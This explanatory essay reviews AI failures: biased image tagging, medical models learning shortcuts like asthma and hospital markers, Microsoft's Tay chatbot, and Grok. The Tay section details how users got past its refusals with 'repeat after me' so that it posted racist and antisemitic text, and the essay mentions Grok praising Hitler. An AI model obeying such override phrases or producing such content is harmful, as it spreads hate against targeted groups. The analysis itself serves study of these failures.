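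Engineers can correct for this by penalising some mistakes more than others. Suppose a photo must show either a person or a gorilla, and they treat calling a person a gorilla as 1,000 times as bad as the reverse. If *p* is the probability that the photo shows a gorilla, the expected penalty for the tag "gorilla" is 1,000 × (1 − *p*), and the expected penalty for "person" is *p*. "Gorilla" is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. The probability for the concert photo would be far lower. However, many real gorillas would go untagged, and the method still fails if the network is both very confident and wrong.

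Someone also has to consider in advance how harmful each error would be. With 1,100 labels, there are about 1.2 million ways to mistake one thing for another. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly told WNYC that a machine might need "thousands or millions of examples" to catch every type of error. But a company could avoid most of the worst errors with a short list of labels that should never appear on a photo of a person. Zunger's "words to be careful about" sounds like such a list.

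### How a good average hides a bad group

A company can test its tagger thoroughly and still miss a fault that affects few of the people in the test. Suppose the test contains 9,500 photos of light-skinned people and 500 of dark-skinned people, and the engineers are using it to choose between two versions of the tagger.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 9,500 light-skinned people | 95 (1%) | 38 (0.4%) |
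| Mistakes on 500 dark-skinned people | 100 (20%) | 150 (30%) |
| All mistakes | 195 | 188 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.05% | 98.12% |

Engineers who look only at overall accuracy will release version B, which makes 50 per cent more mistakes on dark-skinned people than version A. In general, if a group makes up a share *s* of the test and the overall error rate is *E*, the error rate within the group can be as high as *E*/*s*, so the overall rate is a poorer guide to smaller groups. For version A, that limit is 1.95 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 39 per cent.

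Training has the same weakness because the objective is normally an average over all the training pictures, so a small improvement on a large group can outweigh much worse results on a small one.

### What is known about the cause

The best evidence for the usual explanation comes from two former Google employees who worked on the technology. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), they said that the training collection had too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. Both were in a position to know, but they spoke anonymously and eight years after the event.

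Zunger gave a different explanation at the time, citing obscured faces and the "different contrast processing needed for different skin tones and lighting", according to The Guardian. He also said that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs, and another report in the AI Incident Database quotes him saying that it had confused white faces with dogs and seals. A shortage of Black faces in the training data could have made such errors more common for Black users, but Google has not published error rates by skin colour that would show whether it did.

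The more than 80 mistakes are weak evidence of a pattern, because they came from one evening and Alciné tweeted that the app did this only with his pictures of one friend. The app may have repeated a single mistake across similar photos of the same face in the same light.

Some training pictures may also have had racist labels, since people on the web use the word as an insult, but nobody has shown that this happened at Google. The accounts from Zunger and the former employees are compatible, because a network trained on few dark-skinned faces in poor light will probably handle them badly. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states as fact that biased data taught the system to treat skin tone as a sign of species. No published evidence establishes that the system used this shortcut.

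Clarifai, a New York start-up, is a clearer example because someone there had looked at the training data. Metz reports that Deborah Raji, who worked there in 2017, found that over 80 per cent of the faces in one training set were white. The company was also building a pornography filter, which it trained on pictures from pornographic sites and harmless pictures from stock-photo agencies. The people in the harmless pictures were mostly white, unlike those in the pornography, so the filter was learning to treat Black people as pornographic, a shortcut like those in medical imaging. Metz gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

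### Tests of other systems

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured whether commercial software worked equally well on different faces. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photo. The 1,270 faces belonged to members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and their skin types were much better balanced than those in the usual test sets. The paper found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the subjects in two of those usual sets.

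All three products made mistakes on less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was about 21 per cent for Microsoft's product and 35 per cent for IBM's. Microsoft's overall error rate was about 6 per cent, but darker-skinned women, who made up roughly a fifth of the faces, accounted for about 70 per cent of its mistakes.

Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test, adding Amazon's face service, Rekognition. Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men 31 per cent of the time and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, according to Metz. The three original companies had meanwhile cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, so companies could evidently reduce the gap once somebody had measured it. The audits didn't examine the companies' training data, so they don't show how much of the gap came from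 that data. Guessing a person's sex is also a different task from telling people from animals, and neither audit included Google.

Amazon objected to the second audit. Matt Wood, one of its executives, wrote that the researchers' tests were "inconsistent with how the service is designed to be used".

Amazon had made a similar objection in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, tested Rekognition's ability to identify people. The ACLU used the software to compare photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and it wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two-fifths of the false matches. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and the ACLU had kept the default setting, which reports a match at 80 per cent or above. Amazon replied that it advised police to require at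 least 95 per cent, and soon afterwards it recommended 99.

Amazon was right that the threshold mattered. The test involved over 13 million pairs of faces, so 28 false matches is only about one in 480,000. With so many pairs, even a very low error rate produces false matches. A stricter threshold removes many of them but also misses more true matches, and Amazon had let police keep the default of 80 per cent. A stricter threshold also doesn't guarantee equal error rates across racial groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that many of them wrongly matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white ones. The gap varied widely between algorithms. In June 2020 Amazon barred police from using its technology for at least a year.

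### The missing word

WIRED loaded 40,000 pictures into Google Photos for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" worked. Google confirmed that it was blocking the four words that returned nothing.

Five years later, The New York Times tested the app with 44 pictures. The app failed to find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and it could no longer find baboons or orangutans, so Google had apparently widened the block. A Google spokesman said the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had the same gap, and Apple declined to comment. The AI Incident Database lists the missing labels as a separate incident.

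Neither test shows whether Google repaired the underlying classifier, because users can't see the labels it would have assigned. Google said it had diversified its training images. When reporters gave a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, it did not name the animal but brought up photos of other gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell apes from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it.

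Blocking the word can be reasonably defended. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and later left the company, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because few people need to search for gorillas and one mistake can do great damage. With billions of users, even a fault that affects one in a billion will reach somebody. Blocking the word is also quick and certain to work, whereas collecting better data takes time and can go wrong. In 2019, contractors collecting images of dark-skinned faces for a Google phone feature reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

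Blocking the "gorilla" label prevents only the insult. If the software still fails to recognise a person in a dark photo, it will leave the photo untagged or give it another wrong label. That matters little in a photo album, but removing a label would not fix a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

Google has since changed the search itself. In May 2024 it announced a version built on Gemini, its general-purpose AI models (Selier, *Ask Photos*, 2024). After users complained, Google said in March 2026 that it would add a simple switch back to the older search (Ars Technica, *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of either version since 2023, so it is unclear whether the block still applies.

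### Prevention

Google could have prevented the incident by launching the app without labels for apes and monkeys, and adding them only after the tagger had passed a test on dark-skinned people. Leaving the labels out was practical, since Google did so within hours of the complaint, and Flickr's trouble in May had shown why it might be needed.

The test would have to be deliberate. If the fault affected one dark-skinned user in 1,000, 100 dark-skinned employees trying the app would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of finding it. Testing the app on several thousand photos of different dark-skinned people, many in poor light, would have given a much better chance. There is some evidence that testing before release can catch this kind of mistake. A person familiar with the matter told The New York Times that, years later, Google found in internal tests that its Nest security camera was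 mistaking some Black people for animals, and fixed the fault before customers had access to the product.

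## Medical models that learned the wrong signal, 2015 to 2018

Researchers have examined what two kinds of pneumonia model learned, which nobody outside Google could do for its photo tagger. Models that predicted deaths from pneumonia learned to associate asthma with a lower risk, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more intensively. Neural networks that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the image. There are no reports that either kind of model harmed a patient. Researchers decided against using the neural network that predicted deaths, and others built the X-ray networks only as a test.

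### Asthma as a good sign

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a Pittsburgh-based project wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for the task. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The records included 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma.

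*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the eight models, which came from a program that wrote if-then rules. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of no more than about 1 per cent among the patients it called "low risk". The researchers therefore set a higher penalty for calling a patient who died low risk than for the opposite mistake. With a penalty 30 times as high, the program put 1,521 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died. This version classified only 45 per cent of all the test patients correctly. A version with equal penalties classified 90 per cent correctly, but 422 of the patients it called low risk died.

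The program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, described the rule about twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). According to the paper, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient.

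The pattern is well supported. Another of the project's models, a logistic regression, also learned it, and Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same records with a newer method. The explanation is less certain, because they don't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. People with asthma may also have come to hospital earlier in the illness, a possible reason they suggest for similar patterns among patients with chronic lung disease or chest pain.

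### How treatment reverses an apparent risk

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without, and sends 90 per cent of those with asthma to intensive care but only 10 per cent of the others. These figures are invented.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
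| No asthma | 3 of 100 (3%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 93 of 1,000 (9.3%) |

With either treatment, patients with asthma die more often than patients without it. Their overall death rate is still lower because most of them received the better treatment. A model that receives each patient's history and outcome, but not the treatment, will learn that asthma predicts a lower risk of death.

The overall death rate for patients with asthma is the average of the rates under intensive and ordinary care, weighted by the share of patients who received each: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. This correctly forecasts next year's death rate as long as the hospital keeps treating people the same way, but it is the wrong number for deciding who needs intensive care, because that decision changes the weights. If the hospital moved all 1,000 patients with asthma to ordinary care on the model's advice, 200 of them would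 die instead of 65.

As with the spam filter, testing the model on more cases from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake. Adding more hospitals might not help either. The Pittsburgh records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and still showed the pattern, presumably because doctors in most places know that asthma is dangerous.

Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model built from inpatients predicts death in hospital, which is not the same as safety at home. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. If the intensive-care explanation is right, patients with asthma are a clear exception. Sending patients home at random would have provided ideal data, but it would have been unethical. The researchers suggested randomly choosing which doctors received the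 finished model and comparing how the two groups' patients did.

A later study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), included people treated at home among its 2,287 patients from five institutions. That is an improvement, but doctors had still chosen who went home. In the invented table, comparing patients within one column reveals the true effect of asthma only if those patients are otherwise alike. Real doctors also send people to intensive care because they look ill, sometimes in ways the records don't capture.

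### Why the project held back the neural network

The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But on the 14,199 inpatients, the neural network led by only about 0.02, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Choosing a simpler model therefore meant losing little accuracy on those patients.

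Because the rule-writing program had learned that asthma was a good sign, the neural network almost certainly had too. The researchers could have corrected this, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for instance, a network might advise sending them home. Nobody could find such a pattern by reading the network's roughly 600 adjustable numbers. The project went ahead only with models that people could inspect, such as logistic regression, in which a doctor can change the weight on asthma by hand.

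In 2015 Caruana and colleagues tried a more flexible kind of readable model on the old records. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient, plus scores for a few pairs of facts:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, *b* is a starting score, and each *f* is a curve or a small map that can be printed and read. A negative score lowers the predicted risk. Suppose an average patient has a 10 per cent risk, or a total score of about −2.2. If asthma contributes −0.5, the total falls to −2.7 and the risk to about 6 per cent. If a doctor redraws the asthma graph at +0.5, the risk rises to about 15 per cent, and the rest of the model stays the same.

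This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to interpret. The model's graphs immediately showed the asthma pattern. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, two patterns the original project had missed.

People reading the graphs notice only the patterns that look wrong. If good treatment reduced a very high risk to a moderately high one, the graph would look sensible but still understate the danger of sending the patient home. Doctors who remove a misleading score also need other evidence to choose a replacement.

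### X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the labels there also counted cases in which the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

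The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on data from sources not used in its training. The table gives the AUC for each test.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
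| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on images from one hospital system did worse on images from the other. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on images from both systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems and significantly lower, 0.815, on the Indiana images.

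The AUC of 0.931 is misleading even for the two hospital systems that supplied the training images, because the network scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each separately. AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. When the test mixes the two systems, nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, so a network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, which scored 0.861.

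The researchers also set the network trained on both systems to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. On the mixed test, it wrongly flagged about 29 per cent of the images without pneumonia. On the Indiana test, it wrongly flagged 77 per cent of such images, or about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 cases.

### How the network could recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system that had taken each X-ray. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. (*Drop the shortcuts*, a paper on fairness in medical imaging, cites research suggesting that networks for detecting COVID-19 also used such tokens.) Cropping out the token would not have solved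 the problem, because many other parts of the image also revealed its source. When the researchers divided each picture into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough on their own to identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty.

A network trained and used at a single hospital may still learn the wrong signal. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

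A network's ability to recognise hospitals doesn't prove that the pneumonia networks used this information. To test whether they did, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5 per cent in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at these two systems | AUC in Indiana |
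|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two systems. None of that gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, since the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease while keeping the overall rate of disease the same. The evidence that unbalanced training made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. Scores there fell, but with only 39 cases the margins of error overlap.

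Zech and colleagues also warned about shortcuts that external validation would miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A network that learned to detect drains might score well at any hospital but fail to identify untreated patients in an emergency department. As in the asthma case, the data contain the effects of earlier medical decisions.

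### Tests at new hospitals since 2018

Medical models still often lose accuracy at new hospitals. The review article *Clinical AI in Radiology* cites a survey of 83 studies in which almost half of the models tested on external data became at least moderately less accurate, and nearly a quarter became much less accurate.

Newer network designs haven't solved the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several on different collections of chest X-rays. All did well on images from the collection they were trained on and consistently poorly on others, and the size of the drop depended more on which two collections were involved than on the design. The models usually still caught most disease but raised more false alarms. A hospital might correct part of this by using data from its own patients to set a new alarm threshold, but that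 won't help where the model ranks patients badly.

Cleaning the data may not be enough either. A network in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) detected tuberculosis almost perfectly on new images from its own source, but did much worse on two outside collections. After the researchers excluded suspected duplicate images and retrained their models, the improvement on outside images varied between training runs, and a substantial gap remained.

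Other methods target a known shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's predictions separately for groups such as patients with and without a chest drain, so that the difference in disease rates between the groups no longer drives the result. In tests on detecting collapsed lungs, this beat the alternatives by a wide margin. But somebody has to identify the shortcut first. The paper also notes that such methods are very sensitive to how strongly researchers apply the correction, so a setting that works on one hospital's images may need adjusting at the next.

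A patient's earlier medical history can also make a model look better than it is. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) used each patient's history before the X-ray to estimate how likely they were to have a condition. Models did worse once Wang selected and weighted the patients so that this history no longer predicted the diagnosis. They also tended to do worse among patients already at high risk, for whom a mistake may matter most.

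Truly external tests are also getting harder to find, because many recent systems start from large general-purpose medical models already trained on public images. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* disqualified one image collection as an independent test of a model because the model's developers had used it in training. For several other models, the available records didn't show whether the test images had been in the training data.

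### Near misses and prevention

Yampolskiy's list includes the asthma case as a failure of 2015, the year of the paper, but the event took place in the 1990s. In Leveson's terms, it was an error that people found before it could cause a failure. The neural network never advised a doctor about a patient. The case is better described as a near miss, and it is unusually useful because the people involved recorded why they stopped work on the network.

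The X-ray networks are harder to classify. They were unreliable at finding pneumonia at hospitals they had not been trained on, which would be a failure in a medical product, but the researchers had built them to test whether this would happen. The case therefore belongs on a list of known faults more than on a list of incidents. The experiment also gives better evidence about cause than most real incidents can, because the researchers could change one condition and retrain the network.

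Doctors protected patients from the models that predicted deaths by examining a readable model, recognising that its asthma rule was dangerous, and keeping models they could not inspect out of patient care. External validation alone would probably not have caught the rule, because hospitals in 23 states had produced the same pattern.

The X-ray networks needed training data with the same rate of pneumonia from each hospital system. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two training systems and 0.732 on patients in Indiana, so its test results no longer overstated its performance elsewhere. Balancing the data works only for differences that someone has thought to measure, so anyone planning to use such a network would still have to test it first on patients from a hospital that supplied no training images.

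## Microsoft's Tay chatbot, 2016

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about sixteen hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. This seems to have happened because Tay repeated whatever people told it to repeat, and nothing reliably checked its tweets before they appeared. There is better evidence for this than for the usual explanation, that hostile users taught it to talk that way. Tay also produced some offensive tweets that nobody seems to have dictated. Their origin is still unclear because Microsoft never published a technical account.

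### What Tay was for

Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, the age group Microsoft wanted it to entertain. It told jokes, shared horoscopes, commented on selfies and played games such as Two Truths and a Lie. Microsoft described it as an experiment in "conversational understanding" and promised it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

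Microsoft had already succeeded with XiaoIce, a chatbot it released in China in 2014. XiaoIce had 20 million registered users by 2016, and Microsoft built Tay on its technology, according to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016). Both bots could search earlier conversations for ones like the current exchange and rank the possible replies. XiaoIce's developers claimed that its stored scenarios covered 51 per cent of common human conversations. For Tay, Microsoft said it had used anonymised public data, which it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", and text from staff who included improvisational comedians.

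### Sixteen hours on Twitter

*Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016), from the Nigerian outlet TechCabal, put Tay's first tweet at 1:14 p.m., which would be 8:14 a.m. in New York if that is Lagos time. Tay signed off just after midnight. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets according to The Verge (2016), or about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy give 93,000, perhaps because they looked at the account a month later, after Microsoft had deleted many tweets.

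Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a.m. somebody started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan notorious for provocation. For hours its users baited the bot more or less at random. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user stumbled on the phrase "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on /pol/. Thomas doesn't give a time zone, but people had about seven hours left to use the phrase if he meant Eastern time, or about four if he meant Pacific.

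Users could get Tay to post offensive text by writing "repeat after me", waiting for it to reply that it would try, and then sending the text. They could then share a picture of the last message alone, as if Tay had written it unprompted. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows an exchange in which a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The same user then wrote "repeat after me", and Tay repeated the user's text.

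Microsoft accidentally released Tay again on 30 March during testing, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay tweeted about drugs and then got stuck posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second until Microsoft took it offline again.

### Which posts were echoes

The best-known posts came about in different ways.

| What Tay posted | What came before | Type |
|---|---|---|
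| A white-supremacist slogan, the "fourteen words" | A user asked Tay to repeat it | Echo |
| "Okay… jews did 9/11" | A user wrote that Jews had probably done it | Unclear |
| A message over a photo of Hitler | A user sent the photo | Output of the picture feature |
| That the Holocaust "was made up" | A user asked whether it had happened | Composed |
| That the comedian Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism" | A user asked whether Gervais was an atheist | Composed |
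| Praise of Caitlyn Jenner to some users and abuse of her to others | Users tweeted her former name | Composed |

The second entry combines the user's message from Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust SPANISH Case Study* (2025) with the reply as worded in DW's *A racist machine*. Nobody gave a command, but Tay added little beyond "Okay". A program can reply this way without any opinion about the subject. Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, held conversations by picking out keywords in people's statements and rephrasing them.

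Tay's picture feature circled a face and put a message over it. It did the same to a picture of Hitler, apparently because nobody had given it a list of faces to avoid.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many of Tay's offensive posts repeated users' words. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, claims in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that the cause "was almost always dictation". But he published only a small sample, which he admits was not random. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded more cautiously that "many" of the nastiest were copies. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft wouldn't confirm that any particular tweet was genuine. Outsiders can no longer determine the proportion because the originals were deleted and the screenshots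 were often cropped.

### Whether Tay learned from its abusers

Microsoft encouraged the idea that Tay learned from its users. In its first statement, the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) described Tay as first repeating abuse and then having "learned" to produce it unprompted. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) still attributed the episode to users deliberately training the bot.

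To show that Tay learned from hostile users, someone would need to find a phrase they fed to Tay that it later used, without a command, in a conversation with someone else. Thomas originally wrote that dictated text went into Tay's vocabulary for reuse, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. His failure to find any is weak evidence against learning, because he could search only the tweets and screenshots that were still online. Microsoft could test the idea better with its logs, for instance by checking whether unprompted abuse became more common as the day went on.

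The composed posts don't prove that Tay learned from users either, because they could have come from the material it started with. As a hypothetical example, suppose that material contained an exchange in which one person asked "Did the moon landing happen?" and another answered "It was made up". A program that looks for similar questions could give the same answer to a question about the Holocaust before any troll had written to it. This process would also explain why Tay praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner on the same day, since it had no view of her and was drawing on things people had said about her.

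It is still possible that Tay learned its offensive language from users. Tay was supposed to adapt to the people it talked to, and MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) says Microsoft designed it to incorporate text from users, but objects to calling this "learning". Thomas quotes a hobbyist whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on, and his logs suggested that one vitriolic user was the cause.

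The origin of the repeat function is also uncertain. In *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas inferred that it came from ALICE, a free collection of chatbot rules from around 2000, including ones for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". Ottenheimer calls this "scientific proof", which is far too strong. When Thomas tried a public version of ALICE, "repeat this" worked, but it answered "repeat after me", the phrase people used on Tay, with only three dots. BuzzFeed News describes the function as a game, so Microsoft may have included it on purpose.

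The evidence about the lack of a check on output is firmer. Microsoft had some filters. Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that these included filters for vulgarity, and Tay gave nearly identical disapproving replies about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, though a *Washington Post* reporter suspected that staff were writing some of these replies by hand. But the filters evidently didn't cover text that a user had told Tay to repeat, and they let through the remark about the Holocaust, which contains no offensive word.

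### Microsoft's explanation and its critics

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had "implemented a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions, and that its XiaoIce chatbot had gone well in China. But "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", he wrote, and Microsoft had made a critical oversight in not preparing for that specific attack. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

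Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, reply that Microsoft should have expected something like this. Developers of ordinary software can release the same program they tested. But "learning software", which changes itself in response to its interactions, keeps changing after testing, so its developers can't be confident how it will behave. They may not foresee a particular failure, but they can expect that some failure will surprise them. Miller and colleagues therefore want developers to control what such software learns from at first, disclose what they don't know about it, and test and filter it more heavily than other software. They also call for outside review, like that of the boards that approve university experiments on people.

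This argument's weak point is its assumption that learning caused the trouble. If most of the worst posts were echoes, Tay's behaviour was predictable, because it did the same thing every time somebody typed "repeat after me". A tester who knew about the function could have found the problem in a minute. That makes Microsoft's oversight harder to excuse, but it is an ordinary fault in software testing, as Thomas argued, and it would have existed even if Tay had learned nothing.

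In a very similar case in 2015, Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and the website Gawker got it to post passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Fortune pointed this out the day after Tay's launch. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* (2016) that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the established state of the art was higher, though she credited the company for owning up.

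XiaoIce was poor evidence that Tay would be safe. Neff and Nagy note that the Chinese networks where XiaoIce ran are less public than Twitter, where harassment and pranks were already common. A Twitter user who got a shocking reply could show it to thousands of people, which gave users a reason to provoke one. Microsoft had tested the technology on one kind of user and released it to another, so the distribution shift was in the users as much as in the language.

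Neff and Nagy also collected 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, from the two weeks after the launch. They found two broad reactions: some people saw Tay as an innocent program that humanity had corrupted, and others saw it as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying, because the first puts all the agency in the users and the second puts it all in the machine. They propose "symbiotic agency", the idea that a bot's design and its users together produce its behavior. This fits the repeat function well, since producing a tweet took both Microsoft's feature and a user's slogan. But they say they did not set out to explain how Tay became antisocial, so their study is evidence about what people believed and can't show whether Tay learned.

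### An attack or a failure

Yampolskiy's catalogue excludes failures that people cause on purpose, but it includes Tay. If Lee was right that there was a coordinated attack, the entry breaks that rule. Ottenheimer's description of the repeat function as a "backdoor" would also exclude Tay, because it would make the failure a security incident.

The users meant to cause the result, and the rule covers intentional acts in general as well as hacking. It therefore applies even though they broke into nothing and only typed ordinary messages into a public account, using a feature that was open to everyone. Tay's echoes also fail the rule about intended intelligence, because copying a sentence requires no intelligence.

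The posts Tay composed have a better claim to a place on the list. The question about Ricky Gervais looks innocent, and The Verge reported that it came up in an unremarkable conversation. Microsoft had built Tay to give sensible, entertaining answers to such questions, but its answer was offensive and nonsensical. Tay therefore qualifies under Yampolskiy's rules because of a few odd replies, not the slogans that made it famous. Under the wider definition, the slogans count too, because they weren't the playful conversation Microsoft deployed Tay for.

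### Grok, July 2025

Nine years later, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X (formerly Twitter) and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compared the episode with Tay, but Grok works differently. A modern language model doesn't retrain itself on each conversation. In outline, it draws its reply from a probability distribution:

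P(reply | instructions, retrieved posts, user's message; θ)

Here θ stands for the numbers in the model that the company adjusts during training and that stay fixed while people chat with it. Everything to the left of the semicolon can change from one reply to the next. If Tay learned from its abusers, then either its equivalent of θ or its store of phrases changed during the day, and the damage would have lasted until somebody repaired it. With Grok, changing the instructions is enough to alter every reply, and removing the new instructions reverses the effect.

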